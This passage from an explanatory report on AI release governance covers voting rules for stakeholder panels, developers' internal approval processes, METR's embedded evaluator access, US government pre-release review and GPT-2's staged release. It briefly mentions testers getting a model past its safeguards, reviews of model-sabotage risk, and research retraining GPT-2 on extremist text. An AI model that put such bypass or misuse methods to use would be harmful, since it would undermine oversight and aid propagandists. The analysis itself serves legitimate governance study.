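It could also change the result by inviting a slightly different mix of people. With 51 developers, 40 users and 9 maintainers, the maintainers would fall below the 10% threshold and hosted access would win again. With 51 developers, 34 users and 15 maintainers, open weights would have the highest average, at 6.46 against 6.44 for hosted access. At the original ratio of developers to users, maintainers would have to make up just over a third of the panel for vetted access to have the highest average.

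The laboratory could not determine the right group sizes from a census of affected people. A panel that matched the population would contain hardly any maintainers, while one weighted by what each group stands to lose might contain mostly maintainers. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) warns that researchers' unexamined intuitions about whom to include have caused severe harm, often to already marginalised people. *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* (2026) calls it quite challenging to find a fair and transparent way to weight a community's values. Proponents of value-sensitive design haven't settled the matter either, and Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) include power and tensions between values among eight "grand challenges" for the method.

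The rule, the threshold and the make-up of the sample are therefore value choices. A laboratory that announced "stakeholders chose hosted access" would be reporting its own choices along with theirs. The laboratory can set all three before collecting any ratings, explain why it chose them, and publish the full table so that others can try different rules. If an option wins under most reasonable rules, the choice of rule matters less. Here hosted access does well under several rules, but the maintainers, who would bear the worst harm, rate it 1.

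### Arrow's theorem

It might seem that a cleverer rule would avoid these problems. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that there are limits to what any rule can do. Consider a rule that turns people's rankings of three or more options into a single group ranking, and suppose it should meet four conditions:

- It produces a consistent group ranking, whatever rankings people submit.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, the group ranking does too.
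- The group's order for any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always prevails.

Each condition seems reasonable, but Arrow showed that no rule can meet all of them.

Plurality voting violates the third condition, as the coding example shows. Open weights beat vetted access by 45 votes to 15 when hosted access is on the ballot. If the laboratory withdraws hosted access, the 40 users switch to vetted access, which then wins by 55 to 45, even though nobody has changed how they rank the two.

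Comparing the options two at a time and following the majority meets the third condition but can break the first. For example, a panel might split into equal thirds. One third ranks open weights first, hosted access second and vetted access third. Another prefers hosted, then vetted, then open. The last prefers vetted, then open, then hosted. Two-thirds of the panel then prefer open to hosted, two-thirds hosted to vetted, and two-thirds vetted to open. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whoever decides the order of the votes can determine the winner.

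The theorem shows that no rule can guarantee all four conditions for every possible set of rankings, but many actual sets cause no trouble. It doesn't imply that group decisions are meaningless or that all rules are equally bad. In the laboratory's case, the majority comparisons give a consistent order: hosted access, vetted access, open weights, holding back. The laboratory also has a good reason to drop holding back, since all 100 people prefer vetted access to it.

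Arrow's theorem also applies only to rankings, not ratings. Averaging ratings can meet all four conditions if different people's ratings are comparable and don't change when the laboratory adds or removes an option, but both requirements are hard to meet. For example, someone asked to rate only hosted and vetted access may give the one they prefer a 10, then lower it to 7 when open weights are added.

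### Strategic answers

People who know the rule may also change their answers to influence the result, and nobody could prove that a small change was dishonest. If the 45 developers lowered their rating of hosted access from 7 to 6, its average would fall to 6.05 and open weights would win with 6.1.

The other groups could do the same. Suppose the developers rate hosted access 0 and the users rate open weights 0, each to defeat the rival option. Hosted access falls to 3.35 and open weights to 4.5. Vetted access wins with 4.55, although developers and users both sincerely prefer hosted access to it. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed independently in the 1970s that this weakness is general. If a rule uses rankings to choose a single winner, and three or more options can win, either one person dictates the result or someone will sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

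Value dams make exaggeration especially tempting, because a group larger than the threshold can remove an option by reporting a dislike as a strong objection. A laboratory can make this harder by asking objectors to name the harm they expect and explain how the option would cause it. Swing weighting, in which people score improvements instead of release options, makes the effect of a false answer harder, though not impossible, to work out.

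Keeping the threshold secret until everyone has answered would also help, but participants couldn't be sure that the laboratory hadn't picked it afterwards. The laboratory could give the threshold to an outsider before the survey and ask them to publish it once the answers were in.

### Polis and agreement between opposed groups

Voting rules take people's answers as fixed, whereas deliberation lets people change their answers or find something they can accept despite their disagreement. Polis, an open-source program, lets large numbers of people deliberate online. Anthropic used this kind of software in its Collective Constitutional AI experiment.

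*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes software that lets participants submit short statements, on which others vote to agree, disagree or pass. Participants can't reply to one another, which removes one way for arguments to turn into quarrels. The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It then reduces the table to a map on which people who vote alike appear close together, and divides them into opinion groups based on their votes rather than their job titles or demographic labels.

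To find common ground, Polis estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies the shares together. Suppose the coding laboratory's stakeholders form one group of 85 developers and users and another of 15 maintainers, and two statements get the following support. (Polis also makes a small correction for statements with few votes, which the table leaves out.)

| Statement | Agreement among the 85 | Agreement among the 15 | Agreement overall | Polis score |
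|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Publish the weights this year" | 90% | 10% | 78% | 0.09 |
| "Give maintainers a month's warning before access widens" | 70% | 90% | 73% | 0.63 |

The first statement has more support overall, but the second scores seven times as high because both groups accept it. Multiplying prevents a large group's support from making up for a small group's opposition.

In 2015, the vTaiwan project used Polis to discuss how Taiwan should regulate Uber. Participants divided into supporters and opponents of Uber, but both sides backed statements on issues such as passenger safety and insurance. The government drew on the results when it wrote its rules. The case suggests that opposed groups can agree on conditions even when they disagree about the main question. However, this is one success, and its participants chose to take part.

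Agreement of this kind can also leave the hardest part of a decision unresolved. Everyone might accept a month's warning and still disagree about what should happen afterwards. Statements that nobody opposes may be vague, such as "Safety should come first". If only a few maintainers join a discussion of thousands, the software may place them in a larger group, where multiplication no longer protects them.

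### The Habermas Machine

In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024), Google DeepMind researchers tested whether a language model could write a statement that a divided group would endorse. They called the system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that legitimate decisions depend on free and equal discussion.

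People in small groups privately wrote their opinions on a political question. One model used these to draft several possible group statements, and another predicted how each participant would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings with a voting rule and showed the group the statements that did best. Participants then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it. Because the deliberation still used a voting rule, Arrow's theorem applied there too.

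More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time, and outside judges rated the machine's statements higher for clarity and fairness. Participants' positions were closer together after the process, which didn't happen when people exchanged opinions without mediation. According to the researchers' analysis, the revised statements included criticism from participants in the minority while keeping the majority's position.

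Melanie Garson, a conflict resolution specialist at University College London, told the *Guardian* that some minorities might be too small to influence a group statement, yet suffer disproportionately from the result. If the laboratory divided its 100 stakeholders at random into groups of five, about 44% of the groups would contain no maintainer. It could put a maintainer in every group only if there were at least 20 maintainers. Garson also said that the process gave participants no chance to explain their feelings and so develop empathy for people who disagreed with them.

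The researchers acknowledged that their system didn't check facts or keep discussions on topic. That would be a serious gap in a discussion of the coding model, since a group could agree on a statement that rested on a false idea of what attackers can do. Greater agreement isn't necessarily an improvement either, because people may move towards a statement that hides their objections with vague wording instead of answering them. A developer that used its own model to write the statement would also have an interest in the outcome, so it would be better for an independent organisation to run the process.

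### Vetoes, minority rights and better options

A value dam gives a minority a veto only if the minority is large enough. Six maintainers in a panel of 100 would fall below even a 7% threshold, although each would face the same attacks as before. A right, by contrast, protects a person from a certain kind of harm no matter how few others face it. For example, the laboratory could decide not to expose anyone to a known, unrepaired flaw without warning them first. It would then have to warn even a single maintainer, whatever the other 99 people on the panel preferred.

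Vetoes also have drawbacks. If the developers had rated vetted access 1 instead of 3, the 10% threshold would have removed all four options. The laboratory would then need a default, and anyone who preferred the default would have a strong reason to keep objecting. A company that wanted to delay a competitor's release could also block options by getting enough of its allies onto the panel. A veto is easier to defend when objectors must show, as the maintainers can, that they face a severe harm they can't avoid.

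The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, gives less weight to how many people are on each side. Pete Resnick's 2014 guide, *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains that a group reaches "rough consensus" when it has addressed every objection, even if it hasn't accommodated them all. One good technical objection can hold up a proposal that nearly everyone supports, but an objection the group has already answered need not, even if a hundred people repeat it. This partly answers Manders-Huits's complaint, since reasons count for more than strength of feeling. But someone has to judge whether the group has answered an objection, and that is harder when the objection is moral than when it is that software doesn't work.

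Asking objectors what would change their minds can also produce a better option. The maintainers might say they gave hosted access a 1 because attackers could start using it before the maintainers had repaired anything. The laboratory could offer to let the maintainers run the model on their own software for 60 days before opening access to the public. Suppose the developers rate this plan 6, the users 7 and the maintainers 6. Its average would be 6.4, almost the same as for immediate hosted access, and nobody would strongly object. No group would rate it highest, so it would get no votes in a plurality election.

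### Recording dissent

Some people will still disagree with the outcome. A laboratory can publish their dissent along with the decision, as courts publish dissenting opinions. A useful record would give each group's ratings, because the average of 6.5 for hosted access doesn't show the maintainers' rating of 1. It would also include the objectors' reasons in their own words, the laboratory's reply, and any condition under which the objectors would have agreed.

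Dissenters can make an objection like "this is reckless" more useful by adding a prediction that the laboratory can check later, such as "we expect more than ten extra hours of work a week." Moral objections belong in the record too, even though no later event could confirm them.

A published dissent prevents a laboratory from claiming that everyone agreed, but it doesn't protect anyone from an attack, and the laboratory could treat it as an easy substitute for changing its plans. To prevent that claim, the dissenters need to control the wording. METR needed OpenAI's approval before it could publish its account of the gpt-oss review. If maintainers had to accept the same condition, they couldn't be sure that their strongest objection would appear.

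## Who decides, and how far outside input binds

Suppose the maintainers ask the laboratory for 60 days with the coding model before the public can use it. The employee who ran the consultation summarises their request for a safety committee, which makes a recommendation to an executive, who decides. Each summary can leave out some of the maintainers' reasons, and the executive can overrule everyone who read the full request. The request binds the laboratory only if someone other than the executive can stop the release. If the executive doesn't have to record reasons for refusing, the maintainers may never learn whether anyone considered their request.

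### Decision rights inside developers

DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee carried out the last check before the company released AlphaFold 2 in 2021. Its members were DeepMind staff, including researchers, engineers and specialists in ethics and policy. They could suggest changing or slowing a project, or ask for more outside advice. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier credit the committee with a key role in the release in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023). DeepMind described the process in 2022 but didn't say whether its leaders could have gone ahead without the committee's approval.

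Google DeepMind has since adopted a more explicit rule. Under its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, the company can't generally release a model that reaches one of its critical capability levels until a corporate governance body accepts the safety case, a documented argument that the risks are low enough. These bodies are internal councils, so Google's staff can hold up a release but the outside experts they consult can't.

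Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone they appoint decides, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The board can reverse the decision. Delaware's attorney general secured a stronger safeguard when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Under the published terms, the board-level Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. This is probably the firmest check at any of the three companies, and it exists partly because the attorney general could withhold consent to the restructuring. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, so the internal steps may have changed.

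Anthropic's 2024 policy left the decision to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", who had to share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. Under the current policy, the board and the trust must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on competitors' conduct to justify going ahead. Approving a report isn't quite the same as approving a release, but a company would find it hard to defend a release after its own directors had rejected the reasoning.

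None of these arrangements gives customers, maintainers or anyone else outside the company a vote, so outsiders have to persuade an insider. They also depend on the company to learn the reasons for its decisions. Anthropic's published reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) singles this out as the limit of such documents.

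The laboratory with the coding model could improve on this with little effort by requiring the executive, if they refuse the 60 days, to give the maintainers a written explanation that the maintainers are free to publish. The maintainers still couldn't stop the release, but other people could judge whether the explanation was sound.

### Boards with outside members

*The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) argued that developers shouldn't each set their release policies alone, because one careless release of a powerful model could harm everyone, and because companies working separately rediscover the same harms while society suffers the effects. The Stanford group proposed a review board with members from universities, industry and civil society. They wanted the board to include developers, since it might otherwise make unrealistic decisions. But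 they didn't want developers to control it, since the public would rightly distrust such a board.

The board would consider one request at a time. A developer would announce which models were available for study, and a researcher would submit two or three pages explaining the purpose, the kind of access needed and a plan for managing the risks. At least three reviewers, one of them from the developer, would assess the proposal and could question the researcher. The chairs would then recommend approving, rejecting or deferring it. The developer would make the final decision, but everyone could see when it departed from the recommendation. Liang and colleagues hoped that shared norms would grow out of many cases, and that the discussion would sometimes change a developer's mind.

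A researcher who wanted to study how the coding model recognises flaws could have applied to such a board. The board might have recommended letting the researcher work with the weights on the laboratory's own machines, which allows deeper study than a chat window but leaves the laboratory in control. But the proposal covered only research access, so the board would have had no say over opening the model to the public, which the maintainers fear. Nobody appears to have set up the board, and developers still run their own vetting programmes.

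A company can also create an ethics board, either as a department or as a separate organisation working under contract. Schuett and colleagues suggest jobs for it that include advising the directors, reviewing releases and receiving reports from whistleblowers. In a release decision, the board could check the company's risk assessment or commission an outside one, and if its rules allowed, it could delay or veto the launch. Schuett and colleagues generally favour this extra check where the risk is catastrophic, but they warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect the board to catch their mistakes.

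Choosing the wrong members can end a board before it starts work. Google closed its outside advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests over some of the people it had chosen. Giving a board too little power can be just as damaging. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board for three years. In 2022 it announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of the eleven members resigned, which was about the strongest action they could take. Axon's replacement council gives feedback on a limited number of products.

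Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds it through a trust, so the company can't easily cut off the money after a ruling it dislikes. However, restoring a post costs Meta very little, while withholding a finished model could cost a developer billions of dollars. Few companies are likely to promise in advance to obey an order to withhold a model.

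Part-time board members usually depend on what managers show them, so even a board with a veto needs the right to see test results and question engineers, and a budget for its own tests. The coding laboratory could set up a board that included a maintainer, pay for it to run a two-week test with a retrained copy of the model, and let it veto only the publication of the weights. The board could then block the one step the laboratory can't undo, while managers continued to run the hosted version as they saw fit.

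### Government review in the United States

In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which directs a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. The order doesn't make release conditional on the government's approval. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that participation is voluntary and that an executive order can't create licences or penalties unless a law already gives the president that power. The order alone therefore can't block a release.

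The government has other ways to do so. That same month, it asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 and issued an export-control order that shut down Fable 5. After both episodes, a developer may treat a voluntary review as compulsory. De Mooy, a policy consultant writing an opinion piece, suspects that the laboratories cooperate because they expect resistance to be worse for them.

The framework was due in the first week of August, but by 5 August the White House had said it would keep it secret. It had published no criteria for which models the review covers, and no rules on when the 30 days begin, what happens when they run out or how a developer could appeal. About 100 organisations had received early access to models, also without published criteria. The administration had reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, to stop publishing its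 assessments.

This was a change from 2024, when the center's predecessor and its British counterpart tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published their findings. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the published results showed that testers had got the model to give answers its safeguards should have prevented.

De Mooy accepts that a government can reasonably examine models with advanced hacking abilities before release, but objects to keeping the rules secret. For decades, the US has published the thresholds for its export controls, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. The government could likewise publish the capabilities that trigger a review and keep the test questions secret. De Mooy would also set a time limit for reviews, after which the developer could release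 the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it. Each decision would come with written reasons and a right of appeal, and the public would get yearly statistics on the number of models reviewed and the results.

The current arrangement gives developers an informal channel to officials and leaves out most other people. Researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups have no standing to ask for access or object to a decision. Business customers learned in June that the government could switch off a supplier overnight. Foreigners have even less influence. If some of the 15 maintainers live outside the United States, an order like the one in June would cut off their access to the coding model while they were using it to repair their software.

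### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators normally can't block a release either. Their influence depends on whether the developer invites them, what they can see and what they can publish. The UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, reportedly had no part in pre-release testing of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. A government institute with no legal right to examine a model can lose access whenever the developer, or the developer's own government, prefers to go ahead without it.

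Publication can also come too late to affect a release decision. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released the model. Anthropic could act on the findings beforehand, but nobody else could use them to argue for a delay.

That month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan whatever its competitors did. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he promised the evaluators could publish without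 editorial control and that Anthropic would not redact findings merely because they were unfavourable. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

The negotiations that followed were harder. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, says both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Details of how a company trains a model can be valuable to a rival and also necessary for judging the risk. The companies' fear has some basis, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models. METR asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about what the developer had withheld.

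Anthropic announced the result on 15 October. It gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk teams, which is more than other evaluators get. The six had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
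| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions in set categories | None |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | As in the second tier | METR |

In October, Anthropic had reserved employee-like access for METR. But in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) later described SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as having it too.

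METR can say publicly that it considers a redaction unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. This improves on the gpt-oss review, when METR needed OpenAI's approval before publishing anything. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it cannot veto publication.

Embedded staff may also be able to fill a gap in METR's earlier work. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it saw unredacted drafts and internal evidence. It also asked Anthropic to confirm the assumptions on which its assessment would depend, but couldn't publish the answers. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR judged whether Anthropic had explained its evidence, reasoned soundly and supported its claims, but not whether the company had been right to leave some evidence out.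 An evaluator who works from a document that the company has selected can approve the argument without knowing what is missing, and embedded staff have a better chance of finding out.

Evaluators' independence is hard to secure. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic requires evaluators to own no stake in the company and not to depend on it for money or operations. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, so an organisation that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody mentions it.

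Six people also can't read everything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs noted that large banks get teams of resident examiners who follow procedures established over decades. He welcomed the arrangement but called it a pilot. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) praised the original commitment but judged that neither company had delivered the full access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect.

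The evaluators in all three tiers are technical specialists. METR's staff could ask how the coding laboratory handled the maintainers' request, but the maintainers could not make them do so.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) described in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* what Anthropic had done to slow itself down. Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of some new models until its classifiers were better at detecting misuse, with no fixed date. Several news reports confused these two decisions. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes them, whereas Johnson presents the six weeks as a delay to a release.

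Anthropic chose both the original date and the new one, and it will judge in January whether it has made enough progress to begin. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if it wasn't satisfied. None of the published accounts mentions an outsider who asked for the delay or had to agree to it. METR had supplied relevant evidence a few weeks earlier, when it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, but it had no power to make the company act on that estimate.

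The delay was a sacrifice for Anthropic. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. But outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside the company saw the November date or will see training begin. It adds that Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in a filing on 26 October, before its shares went on sale. It takes this as evidence that the delay was genuine, because a company can face legal penalties for a false statement in a prospectus.

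Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, but the index company MSCI was adding them to its global indexes that day, which forces many funds to buy, so the rise doesn't show that investors reward caution. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes mounting criticism from people in the safety community whom the company once counted among its closest allies.

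An embedded evaluator could confirm that training hadn't started before January, which would answer the complaint that nobody can verify the delay. But it wouldn't give anyone outside Anthropic a say in when the delay ends.

### Whether outside review should bind

Amodei himself doesn't think developers should keep this much discretion. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Mathur explains that Amodei wants a law that requires government agencies, or testers they license, to examine every leading model, and lets regulators block its release, training or internal use if they find the risk unacceptable. Johnson adds that Amodei would rather stop a model until its safeguards catch up than cap the computing power companies use for research, because stopping the model gives them a reason to build better safeguards.

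A company can rewrite its own promises, which is a strong reason for a binding rule. A law would also apply to the company's competitors. In 2023, for example, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without having defined the fourth in the detail it had promised. Anthropic replied that it had replaced the 2023 policy in 2024, and that the new policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level. Both accounts can be true, and either way, people who had relied on the original promise had no remedy.

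Opponents expect a regulator to be slow and clumsy. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. Kahn (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Speed is still a fair concern. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* notes that almost three years passed between the launch of ChatGPT and California's SB 53, a fairly light transparency law. It concludes that legislators shouldn't wait for more evidence before writing binding rules, but one could also conclude from the same dates that the rules will always describe the previous generation of models.

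A regulator can also be easy to satisfy. thezvi doubts that anyone could write requirements for a risk report that a determined company couldn't game, and complains that outside tests are now routine but have few consequences. A legal power to block releases would give the tests consequences, but it wouldn't improve them, and it would give companies more reason to game them.

Developers know their own models best and can act without proving anything to a court. A regulator, for example, might have struggled to order the November delay when nothing had gone wrong. Discretion can therefore produce more caution than a law would require. However, the people exposed to the risk can't count on this caution, because a company can also choose to end a pause to make money.

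Unlike the other two approaches, confidential government review lets officials check a model against classified information about what attackers are planning. Officials also have good reason to hide test results that would show an attacker where to look. But they don't need to hide the threshold, the deadline or the outcome. If they do, a developer can't prepare for the review, and the public can't tell a security decision from a political favour.

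Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body. With common standards, every developer could know in advance what its tests must show, and could less easily use less careful competitors as an excuse. The standards would bind only if a regulator or a court enforced them, or if large customers refused to buy models that failed. Because acceptable risk is partly a moral question, the body would need some members who aren't engineers from the companies.

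The case for a binding decision is strongest when nobody can reverse the release. For open weights with dangerous capabilities, an outside veto with published thresholds and a firm deadline seems worth the delay, even if the test methods stay secret. For hosted models, an evaluator who is free to publish may often be enough, because the developer can still respond to the findings.

Under any of these arrangements, the maintainers would depend on someone else to raise their concerns. A licensed tester would measure how many flaws the coding model exploits, and a regulator would ask whether the danger to the country was acceptable, but neither would necessarily consider how long 15 volunteers need to repair their programs. A law could give people in their position the right to submit evidence during the review and to receive a written answer before it closes. The regulator could still refuse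 them the 60 days, but the laboratory couldn't publish the weights until the maintainers had received an explanation.

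## Learning after release

Any explanation the maintainers receive before release depends on forecasts. For instance, the laboratory might tell them that the coding model will add no more than ten hours a week to their work. Once people are using the model, the laboratory can check that figure. If the figure is wrong and the model is still on the laboratory's own servers, the laboratory can also act.

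### Forecast, collect, review, adjust

Suppose the laboratory gives the maintainers their 60 days. Before opening hosted access to the public, it writes down that it expects at most ten extra hours of work a week for each maintainer, and fewer than ten faulty repairs in every 200 that users accept. Next to each forecast, it writes what it will do if the forecast proves wrong, such as limiting how many reports one user can send.

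Some forecasts, such as a list of the flaws the model finds most easily, would help attackers. The laboratory could at first publish only the forecast's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text. Nobody can work back from the code to the text, but once the laboratory reveals the text, anyone can check that it hasn't changed. Anthropic did this for unfixed software flaws, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026).

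The laboratory then collects evidence. Its logs record what users asked for, but not what they did with the answers. After an attack, a hospital usually can't tell which tools the attacker used, so someone has to compare the hospital's records with the laboratory's. For the first forecast, the maintainers can keep a simple weekly record of their hours.

Reports vary in urgency. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes scoring each new way to bypass a model's safeguards on four criteria: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would help the laboratory respond to the worst reports first, but it would not cover a maintainer's complaint about overwork.

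In the review, the laboratory shows stakeholders the results beside the original forecasts. If maintainers are spending 14 hours a week on reports, they can help the laboratory work out whether one careless user is responsible or the plan was wrong. The laboratory then widens access, changes the model or its conditions, or withdraws the model. If the weights are open, the laboratory can't take some of these steps, and others are less effective.

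| Step | Hosted access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| State forecasts | Possible | Possible |
| Collect evidence | Usage logs as well as outside reports | Outside reports and whatever users choose to share |
| Review with stakeholders | Can affect this release | Can affect the next release |
| Widen access | Admit more users or lift limits | Publish a more capable version |
| Change the model | Reaches every user | Reaches only people who download the new version |
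| Withdraw it | Possible | Ruled out |

### GPT-2, from February to November 2019

A developer that publishes weights can still learn from one version before publishing the next. OpenAI tried this with GPT-2, a language model that continues a piece of text. It had trained four versions and worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It published them from smallest to largest, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Nine of the paper's fifteen authors worked at OpenAI.

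| Date (2019) | Version published | Published alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper describing the model |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions, and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A first report on social impacts |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a better detector |

Four research groups studied GPT-2 under agreements with OpenAI. The standard terms required partners to report on their work every four weeks and to submit any manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, but only on safety grounds.

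Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether readers would believe GPT-2's news stories. In their first study, they picked the most readable stories by hand. Readers found those from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. The two larger versions scored around 75%, statistically similar to the score for real *New York Times* articles.

A spammer producing thousands of stories wouldn't pick them by hand, so the follow-up used 300 automatically cleaned stories from each version. About 200 people per version rated a story's believability, accuracy and clarity, which the researchers combined into a score from 1 to 10. The averages, from the smallest version to the largest, were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. The difference between the two largest versions was not statistically significant, although 19 people gave the largest a perfect score and 14 gave one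 to the second largest. Many readers who noticed errors explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

These results supported publishing the largest version. But they date from October, and the bigger jump in credibility came with the 774-million-parameter version, which OpenAI had already published in August. If that jump had alarmed anyone, OpenAI would have been too late to withdraw that version. All the stories also began with the first sentence of one article about a North Korean cargo ship, so the scores may not apply to other kinds of fake news.

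Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies retrained GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist. They generated about 50 samples from each retrained model and found that the text generally kept to the ideology of its source. An existing detector missed most of this text but almost never flagged human writing, so if it flagged even 1 or 2% of a group's posts, investigators would have reason to suspect the group of posting machine-written text. The other partners, at the universities of Oregon and Texas, were still studying bias and detection, and the November report gives no results from them.

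OpenAI's detector recognised text from the largest version of GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy, in a test where half the samples were machine-written. It would be less useful where machine-written text is rare. If 1% of a million posts were machine-written and the detector classified 95% of each kind correctly, it would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human-written ones.

OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring websites and forums known for spreading disinformation and organising hate groups. It found discussions of misuse, including a few explicit plans, but no sign that anyone had written code to carry them out. Most of the people involved had little technical knowledge, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. It thought state-backed groups and other skilled, well-funded attackers were the most likely to have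 the means and motive to misuse the model, but acknowledged that it could hardly observe them.

### Whether staging taught anything

Others could build a similar model while OpenAI was still studying its own. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish the result, but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Two students at Brown University published a similar model in August 2019, partly to show that doing so was feasible. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, who doubted that staged release had been particularly useful "because the work is very easily replicable", though she thought it might set a precedent.

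Solaiman and colleagues partly agreed. They wrote that once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and published a small version, motivated people could reproduce the larger versions whatever OpenAI did. OpenAI had also been largely unable to find out how much progress other groups had made, so it didn't know how much time a delay would gain.

Replication makes staged release less effective as a barrier, but it affects learning less, since readers would be as likely to believe a story from a copy as one from the original. Staging also let people who had no agreement with OpenAI contribute. Adelani and colleagues, for example, retrained the 124-million-parameter version to write convincing fake reviews and reported that the best detection method caught them with 97% accuracy. They needed the published weights for this, whereas OpenAI could have arranged the Cornell study without publishing anything.

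There is much less evidence that staging prevented harm. Nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had published all four versions in February, and GPT-2 may not have been very useful to propagandists. OpenAI also didn't say beforehand what credibility score or amount of misuse would have stopped the final release. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that it was hard to weigh benefits against harms before publication, and called for better frameworks.

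### What a clean record can show

OpenAI found minimal evidence that GPT-2 was misused, but it couldn't count how often people used downloaded copies. With hosted access, a developer can at least count sessions, and so calculate how reassuring it is to find no misuse.

Let p be the probability that a session causes harm. If the sessions are independent, the probability of no harm in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this is very close to e^(−np). The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

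e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

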